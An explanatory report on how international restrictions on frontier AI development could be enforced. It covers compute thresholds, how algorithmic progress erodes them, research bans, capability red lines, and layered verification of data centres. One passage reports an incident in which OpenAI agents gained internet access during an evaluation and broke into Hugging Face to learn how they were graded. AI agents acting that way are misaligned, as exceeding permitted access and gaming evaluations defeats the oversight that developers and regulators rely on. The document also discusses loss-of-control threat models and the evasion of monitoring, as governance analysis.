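# Conditions for enforcing international restrictions on dangerous AI development

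## What enforcing a limit on AI development would involve

Under an international restriction on AI development, states would agree not to build certain AI systems or let anyone under their jurisdiction build them. The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and especially superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Enforcing such a restriction means preventing, stopping or punishing breaches, and so deterring them.

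As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of AI. The United States and China held a summit in September that ended without one (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In November, the two countries' leaders agreed only that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

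Research groups have drafted international agreements to limit AI development. One of the most complete, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

### Why hardware is the usual handle

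A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The stage that uses the most computing power is usually pre-training, in which the network works through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The result is a file of weights, which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run.

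Analysts measure the arithmetic in a training run in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, put the largest known training run in mid-2026 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that the figure for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip the field uses as a unit of measure, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take a single H100 some 40,000 years, and 100,000 of them about five months.

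Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into data centres with very fast internal links. The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It had the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

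Objects of this size are hard to hide and slow to build, which is largely why nearly every proposal works through hardware. Software is easy to copy, and researchers carry their ideas with them. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft argues for controlling chips on the grounds that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while the hardware passes through a few bottlenecks on its way to the user. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, lists these bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

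Limiting hardware is still an imperfect way to control AI development. Data centres run many jobs at once, and counting chips does not show whether they are answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model. Capability also depends less on the number of chips than it once did. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, also lets followers catch up with relatively little compute. But it cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it requires a stronger model to already exist, so hardware limits most constrain the developers trying to build the most capable models first.

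### The dangers drafters have in mind

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, names four catastrophes that restrictions should prevent. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals at odds with human interests and humans can no longer correct them. Barnett and Scher consider this the default result of building superintelligence soon. The second is misuse, for example by terrorists who want a biological weapon. The third is war between great powers over AI, and the fourth is a lasting authoritarian order, which one state could impose if AI gave it a decisive advantage.

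Enforcement depends partly on which of these dangers a government believes in. If it fears loss of control, a breach by an ally is as bad as one by an enemy, and it has reason to restrain itself even when nobody is watching. If it fears a rival's dominance, it would like everyone bound except itself. If it fears misuse, it has reason to focus on guarding finished weights from theft and restricting who may use them.

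The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise. They think AI will spread and change society as earlier technologies did. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that if this view is right, drastic interventions against superintelligence would make matters much worse. In a sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they prefer to spread defences across society. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, since biological weapons, for example, look easier to use than to stop. Even readers who share MIRI's fears have reason to take the brittleness objection seriously, because the hardware strategy depends mostly on one input.

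Events in 2026 sharpened the disagreement but did not settle it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Many safety researchers treat the incident as a failure of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between this view and that of cybersecurity specialists.

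Governments are divided too. Mills reported that after the September summit President Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, while President Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Neither position amounts to accepting a cap on development.

### Verification is not enforcement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. It treats enforcement as a separate component of an agreement. The distinction matters because discovering a forbidden training run does not stop it.

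Verification can also give states confidence that their rivals are complying, which enforcement cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues for studying verification on the grounds that states may refuse to limit themselves at all if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Reliable verification can therefore sustain an agreement for years even if no party ever breaks it. A coalition that punished suspected violators without good evidence would give honest members little reason to stay.

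Analysts have so far studied how to verify compliance more closely than how to respond to violations. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into rules, institutions that apply them and penalise violations, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and inspections. Their analysis covers only the technical mechanisms and sets aside law, commerce and sovereignty. They compared eight proposals and found that these offer more for policing known facilities than for finding hidden ones, although they expect detection to fail first as violations require less computing power.

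### A chain of conditions

Enforcement can stop a breach only if several steps succeed in order. First, the parties need a limit whose breach they can recognise, such as a cap on training FLOP. If the limit were a ban on "dangerous AI", they would argue about what "dangerous" means. Second, somebody must detect the breach. Third, an authorised body must issue a timely compliance finding, which is a formal ruling on whether a party has broken the rules. Pre-training takes weeks or months, so a ruling that takes a year would come after the weights exist and perhaps after someone has copied them. For this reason, MIRI's draft gives an accused state five days to answer an inquiry. Fourth, governments with the means to respond must decide to use them, despite some harm to their own interests. Finally, the response must either physically end the project or persuade the violator to give it up.

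Invented figures show how these conditions combine. Suppose the limit is clear, so that the first condition holds. Let the chance of detecting a given breach be 0.8. If detection succeeds, let the chance of a timely finding be 0.7; given a finding, let the chance that governments act be 0.5; and if they act, let the chance that the response works be 0.6. The chance that enforcement stops the breach is then

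0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168,

or about 0.17. No single step looks hopeless, yet five breaches in six go through. The numbers are illustrative and rest on no measurement.

These probabilities can be multiplied only because each is conditional on the step before. The 0.5 is the chance that governments act once they have a ruling, which may be much higher than the chance of their acting on a rumour. The steps also affect one another. Earlier detection can raise the last probability as well as the first, because catching a project in its first month leaves time for sanctions to hurt.

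Suppose the parties spend heavily on satellites and inspectors until they detect every breach. Raising the chance of detection from 0.8 to 1 increases the overall chance of stopping a breach from 0.17 to just 0.21. Raising the chance that governments act by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.7, would increase it to 0.24. In general, raising one link by a fixed amount adds that amount multiplied by all the other links, so the same improvement helps most at the weakest link. The overall chance also can't exceed the weakest link. If the chance that governments act is 0.5, enforcement would stop only half of all breaches even if every other link were perfect.

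A would-be violator can make the same calculation. Suppose a successful breach brings a gain, and a successful response wipes out that gain and imposes a penalty. If the probability of a successful response is 0.17, the penalty must be about five times the gain (0.832 divided by 0.168) for the breach to have no expected benefit. If the probability is one half, the penalty need only equal the gain. When a violator expects to gain control of the most powerful technology in existence, a penalty five times as large may not be available, and raising the probability of a successful response becomes the more practical way to deter a breach.

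### Three kinds of target

How strong each link is depends on whom the enforcers face.

A limit is easiest to enforce against a company in a state that has joined the agreement and intends to keep it, because the state can use ordinary law. A regulator can demand records, a court can order a data centre to shut down, and police can carry out the order. MIRI's draft has each party create or empower a domestic agency for such purposes. One government can both decide to act and act effectively, but its resolve is doubtful because the offender may be its most valuable firm. The five largest data centres that Epoch AI lists are all in the United States, so for now only the US government could readily stop the companies best able to break a limit. Other states would need some way to check that it did.

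*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accounts for the possibility that a government could breach the limit itself, spending billions of dollars on a secret project and potentially billions more on defeating verification.

A coalition of major powers would have considerable leverage over a weaker state, one without nuclear weapons or a chip industry. It could begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, as in the MIRI draft, and stop further chip deliveries, though chips already in the country would keep working. The steps before coercion would be more difficult, because a weaker state may not have joined the agreement. A state outside the agreement owes inspectors no access, which makes detection harder. It also has broken no promise, so it cannot be found non-compliant, and the coalition must find some other legal ground for coercing it.

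A nuclear-armed rival is the hardest case, because using force against it risks a war that could be as destructive as the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. Milder pressure is also less effective. China makes its own AI chips, and Huawei has filled a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with its Ascend chips, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site's capacity at only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. Cutting off foreign supplies would slow such a country but not stop it. In the worked example, the chance that governments act might drop from 0.5 to 0.1. The total would then fall to 0.03, and perfect detection would raise it only to 0.04.

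Some strategists would raise that number by having rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Otherwise, an agreement between nuclear powers has to depend on each side's own wish to see the limit survive. The most credible penalty for a rival is that everyone else will resume development as well. That might deter a government that fears falling behind, but anyone whose main fear is loss of control would see it as a second disaster on top of the violation.

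## The limits proposed and how fast they go out of date

Enforcement first requires a limit whose breach the parties can recognise. Arms-control treaties have often used numerical limits for this purpose. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement. MIRI's draft cites both as precedents, because a number prevents arguments about what a treaty's words mean.

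An AI limit also has to apply before the dangerous system exists. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test a system for that. The draft therefore bans training above a fixed amount of computation and presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove how much computation a developer used but not what the developer intended.

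A numerical limit on training needs rules for counting operations. Chips run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers, so a developer could claim that 8-bit operations should count for less than 16-bit ones. The draft counts either the raw total or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It also limits clusters of chips, and treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a job. Inspectors can check a limit on chips by counting them, but to check a limit on training they need a record of what the chips did over weeks or months.

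### What the proposals would cap

A compute threshold is an amount of computation or computing capacity above which AI work must be monitored or licensed, or is illegal. Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared: MIRI's; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which describes a "pause button" for large training runs; *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that gives no figure and leaves the threshold to government AI safety institutes.

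| Proposal | Training ban | Training that needs oversight | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Above 10²⁴ FLOP; above 10²³ for further training of existing models | Above 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | 10²⁰ FLOP a second (about 100,000 H100s), as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP a second (about 100 H100s), ban above 10¹⁹ (10,000) |
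| *Keep the Future Human* | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP a second (about 1,000 H100s), ban above 10²⁰ (100,000) |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Pause if audits find unacceptable risk | Above a threshold that the institutes choose | No figure |

Two of these limits are less strict than they look. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ as a strict ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Aguirre's 10²⁰ limits how fast a developer may run a model, not how many chips anyone may own.

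The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Miotti and Aguirre would cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used in the largest known run. If the record keeps growing fivefold a year, some developer will pass 10²⁷ around the end of 2026, so that cap would now roughly freeze the frontier where it is. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would push the frontier back a long way. It is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, and a run that just reached it would cost around a million dollars.

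None of these figures is based on a measurement of danger. MIRI says nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, and compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, when it is sensible to brake hard. Lawmakers have been less cautious. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 does so above 10²⁶, but neither law bans anything at those levels.

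### How long a breach would take

At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, a thousand H100s would reach MIRI's ban in

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. MIRI's own figures are 7.3 days and two years, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and chips working at half their peak speed. On either assumption the two limits fit together: a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to break the ban in any practical time.

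By contrast, a large site such as Colossus 2, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under half an hour and 10²⁷ in 19 days at the same rate per chip.

The 16-chip limit is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not exceed the limit by accident. A companion version of the draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, notes that 16 is twice the number that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called clearly safe. MIRI did not set the limit lower partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, and it doubts that states could reliably monitor even 16-chip clusters.

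### Why the same number permits more each year

FLOP can serve as a proxy for danger because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. But this relationship, which researchers call a scaling law, holds only while methods and data stay the same. It predicts a model's average error on text, and nobody can reliably infer from that error whether a model can, for example, design a pathogen.

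Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computation, a trend known as algorithmic progress even though better data accounts for much of it. The most-cited estimate, from 2024, is that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a little under a threefold fall each year, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still builds on that estimate. It also reports that the price of running models to reach a fixed score on a test of hard science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of better hardware.

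Studies of newer models give higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated about sixfold a year with its main method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold or 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averaged the results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviewed this literature and gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

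The range is so wide because there is little data. A common method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least computation, and fit a line through them over time. Often only a few models qualify. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. A line through those two models alone would imply a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or 244-million-fold a year.

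MIRI's figure measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Followers can use distillation, which doesn't help developers build something new. The range of 16-fold to 60-fold is therefore relevant to how soon a small group could copy an existing dangerous model, but it is probably too high for predicting how soon a capped training run would produce the first one.

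Suppose a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP today produces the most capable model the parties will tolerate. If the compute needed to match that model falls threefold each year, the parties must divide the limit by three every year to hold capability at that level. After three years, the limit must be 10²⁴ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Where the 10²⁴ limit must stand after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
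|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 months |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 67 days |
| Tenfold | 10²¹ FLOP | 43 hours |
| Twentyfold | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 hours |

Even at the threefold rate, MIRI's two limits would no longer match after three years. To keep the original five-year margin, the parties would have to shrink the unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. At the tenfold rate, the ban threshold would fall below the level at which MIRI would begin monitoring. If the parties instead left the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, a legal run after three years would match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today. At Epoch AI's best guess, three years of progress would cover the whole gap between the strictest and loosest proposed bans. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), this progress leads to a point where a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and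 governing AI through computation is no longer feasible.

A cap might slow this erosion, because some improvements help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it estimated for 2017 to 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. According to Epoch AI, the modern Transformer in these experiments was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate if computation stops growing, however good the algorithms become.

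It would be unwise to rely on this. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the 88 per cent comes from extrapolating their results to runs 100,000 times as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also points out that researchers under a lasting constraint might learn to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. And progress can come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. After a similar invention, even a limit revised every year could suddenly be two years out of date.

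### What a training total leaves out

Limits on clusters work best while training a model requires chips to be in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this constraint to weaken as training methods need less communication between chips, so that the same computation can run in smaller facilities or on consumer hardware. MIRI defines a cluster to include chips working on the same job wherever they are, and would cap the memory of unmonitored clusters to make scattered training harder. A training run spread over many sites would still be illegal, but inspectors would have to find many small sites instead of one large one.

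Developers can also move computation to a later stage. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A ranking by total FLOP would have rated GPT-5 as the less dangerous of the two. Proposals differ in what they count. *Keep the Future Human* adds the computation used for fine-tuning, and for preparing the data for it, to the original model's total, while some other proposals count only pre-training.

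A training limit also does not cover the computation that models use while answering. MIRI's draft does not limit it because its drafters judged the models of August 2025 too weak for running them to advance superintelligence research much. They accept that this changes once someone trains a model that can do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research. Governments would then have to police every use of such a model, which is much more invasive than policing its training.

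No training limit can recall models whose weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. MIRI concedes that states cannot stop people from using these copies, and would instead ban training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in six months, but would need five years to reach the limit in the main ban, so the ban on further training offers much weaker protection. That protection also weakens each time a developer publishes a stronger model before an agreement takes effect.

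### Banning the research itself

If better methods keep undermining the limit, states could try to stop people from developing them. MIRI's draft restricts four kinds of research: training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or cut the computation it needs, methods for training outside monitored facilities, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Applied work such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. A technical body would decide which restricted topics states must monitor and which they must prohibit, and nobody could fund, publish or teach the prohibited ones. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

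The most obvious objection is that nobody can define the forbidden research. Whether an idea would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence is a matter of opinion, and a technique invented for medical images may also improve general-purpose models. The rule has no measurable threshold, which is what makes a FLOP limit attractive. MIRI's partial remedy is a list of approved techniques. Any training run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the list, so inspectors can check the code for unlisted methods instead of judging where an idea might lead. This works only for runs that somebody has declared.

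A second worry is scientific freedom, and MIRI grants that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". One uncomfortable precedent is American law, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. MIRI argues that letting research continue would be worse, because governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which it considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The argument is sound on its own terms, but it will persuade only people who already think that superintelligence must be stopped.

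It is also difficult to police what people know. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Around 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The drafters think a ban could still work because most researchers want legal, paid and respectable jobs and would leave a field that lost its funding and journals. Biologists agreed to avoid some genetic experiments after the Asilomar conference of 1975. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

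Monitoring human researchers will be less useful as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier, and reads this as a sign of help from AI. MIRI acknowledges that a research ban would be harder to verify if systems able to do AI research became widespread. No one knows how much time a ban would gain, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question to future work. One reader of MIRI's proposal wrote that if 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, enforcement at that level would be impractical and the plan should not depend on it.

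### Limits on what a system can do

A treaty could instead set red lines, meaning abilities that no AI system may have. Candidates include helping people acquire weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and carrying out AI research. Such a limit is tied directly to danger and doesn't go out of date as training takes less compute. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be banned whether its training took 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²¹.

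Proving that a model has crossed the line is much harder. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test can change the result considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every ability that might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous either, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. A randomised trial with novices would be more convincing, but it would be slow and could begin only once the model existed. By then someone might have stolen the weights, or the model might already be out of control.

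Because these tests are so uncertain, much depends on who has the burden of proof. If an accuser must show that a model is dangerous, the project can continue after an ambiguous result. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety, so an ambiguous result would stop the project. That rule is easier to enforce, but it would block many harmless systems. Nuclear regulators can require a numerical estimate of risk, and the American goal for new reactors is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the risk from a new model.

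The Conditional AI Safety Treaty combines the two approaches. It uses computation as a filter, as LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also recommends. AI safety institutes or other public bodies periodically test models above the threshold during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited auditors check the developer's security and management. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the state must make sure that development pauses. This targets danger better than a flat ban, but a government that wanted its own company to continue could easily dispute the finding.

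Al Ramiah and colleagues would use tests only to adjust the FLOP limit. Whenever a model reached a given score with less computation than the previous best, regulators would lower the limit to match, with a wide margin for error. Inspectors could still identify a breach by counting FLOP, and the tests would only have to compare models, which is easier than certifying them. This looks like the most enforceable of the proposed combinations, at least while only large facilities matter. But a site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect reliably, can already complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

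## Checking what declared data centres are doing

A declared facility is a data centre that its state has reported to the other parties and opened to checks. Inspectors who visit can count the chips but cannot see what the chips are computing. The owner could show them by handing over its code, data and model weights, but these are what a rival would most like to steal.

### Proving a claim while keeping secrets

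A state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may make itself less secure. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. The report plans for the worst case, in which armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and a treaty covers even that work. An agreement that exempted military data centres would be easier to negotiate, but it would leave each state free to train any AI model it liked inside them.

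The usual proposal is to check a few narrow claims about a data centre and reveal nothing else. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds prototypes for this purpose, gives examples. An owner might claim that its chips only run finished models (inference) and do no training, that it is running a particular model that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows code and data the parties have approved. Inspectors would check the claim without seeing the model's weights, the training data, customers' data or the test questions.

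*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the owner says it is, and that no other work was done on the known chips or at undeclared sites. Undeclared sites pose a separate problem.

For known chips, the second task is what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, calls compute accounting. The owner keeps a record of what each chip did, inspectors check it, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to have allowed a violation.

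The owner of a larger site must explain a larger share of its chip-hours. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 needs about 690,000 hours to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its owner could leave 9 per cent of them unexplained and still prove that no such run took place that month. The owner of a site as large as Colossus 2 would have to explain more than 99.9 per cent. Unexplained hours also add up from month to month, so the margins would have to be tighter than these figures suggest.

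### Six layers of monitoring

Baker and colleagues describe six verification methods, which they call layers because each one, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own and would compensate for failures in the others.

**Security features in the chips.** Some AI chips already have features that protect customers' data. Secure boot lets a chip start only with software that carries an approved signature. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read, and gives outsiders a signed statement of which code is running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published, proposes extending these features to a whole data centre and adding access controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could watch. The owner could then prove facts about a model's general design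 without revealing its weights.

Security features on the chip could show inspectors more of what it does than any other layer of verification could. But inspectors would have to trust the chip, and neither the Chinese nor the US government has much reason to trust a security feature designed in the other's country. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-funded state trying to defeat their security. If they cannot, the parties might have to replace the chips.

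A **network tap** is a separate device that copies the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare the traffic with the declared work. Engineers could add taps to chips already in use, although the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. One such design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that may destroy the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

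The same processor could also restrict which other chips its chip exchanges data with. It could then enforce the limit as well as check it, but whoever controlled the processors could shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

**Analogue sensors** measure physical quantities such as power use, from which inspectors can estimate how much computing took place. If the declared jobs account for less computing than the estimate, the register is incomplete. Scher and Thiergart expected inspectors to have difficulty telling types of work apart by power use alone when a determined state is trying to disguise them.

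A recent experiment is more encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that a chip drew while it was idle, training a model or doing inference. He fitted a statistical model only to the current from the permitted activities, idling and inference, so it needed no examples of cheating. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When he alternated training with declared inference, a continuous monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

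The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if the rate held and each chip at a site with 100,000 chips had its own monitor, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would need a quick way to dismiss most of them. A more serious weakness is that the monitor depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model while making that recording, the monitor can miss later training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the first recording closely.

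**Whistleblower programmes.** A large secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues propose that states protect and reward staff who report violations privately and within a narrow remit. States could start such programmes with relatively little preparation. How well the programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the state, which can choose its staff for loyalty.

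Inspectors can interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies. Better lie detection might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

**National intelligence agencies** can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into networks without the other state's consent. But third parties find such evidence hard to check, which matters if an international body has to rule on a breach.

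Several layers of verification could catch violations that a single layer would miss. Suppose, for illustration, that three layers each miss a given violation 40 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But a government planning a breach would prepare for all of them at once, so their failures would tend to coincide and the chance of all three missing it would be higher.

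Baker and colleagues designed the layers for thousands of AI chips working for several months. A thousand H100s could exceed the limit in MIRI's ban in 29 days, so enforcing a limit that low would require finer monitoring than the layers were meant to provide.

An owner could also refuse to let inspectors install or read a device. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal itself as a violation, and that nuclear inspection practice already allows a presumption of guilt. An accuser would then not have to prove what happened inside a building it could not enter.

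### A computer that both sides can trust

Taps and sensors produce records full of secrets, and somebody has to analyse them. The inspecting state can steal the secrets if it does the analysis on its own computers, while the inspected state can falsify the result if it does the analysis on its own.

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked and neither controls alone. Each state would first install monitoring hardware in its own data centres. This hardware would do only a few simple things, so that a suspicious expert could examine it more easily. The jointly verified data centre would then run agreed tests on confidential material and release only the results. A test might check whether a job was inference on an approved model.

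The scheme does not depend on favourable technical trends. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres would need monitoring hardware as well as large ones. Even so, they judge that states could verify rules for data centres after five years of serious effort, though they could not do so today. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armies will not open them to inspection.

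Building the shared data centre is itself difficult, because each side must be sure that the other has not tampered with the chips or software. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to avoid most of this difficulty. The owner keeps the full record of what its chips did and gives inspectors only a hash of each entry, a short code computed from the contents. The hash reveals nothing useful about the entry, but if the owner later alters the entry, it will no longer match the hash. Inspectors can then choose entries at random and require the owner to submit them to a secure computer, which reports only an agreed fact about each.

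The inspectors must trust that computer to report accurately, and the owner must trust it to reveal nothing more. The design tries to satisfy both by repeating computations and cross-checking the results, instead of relying on a chip that both consider safe. The only parts both sides must trust are simple analogue ones, which both can examine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper on MIRI's website, sets out the same approach and proposes keeping the computer disconnected from any network.

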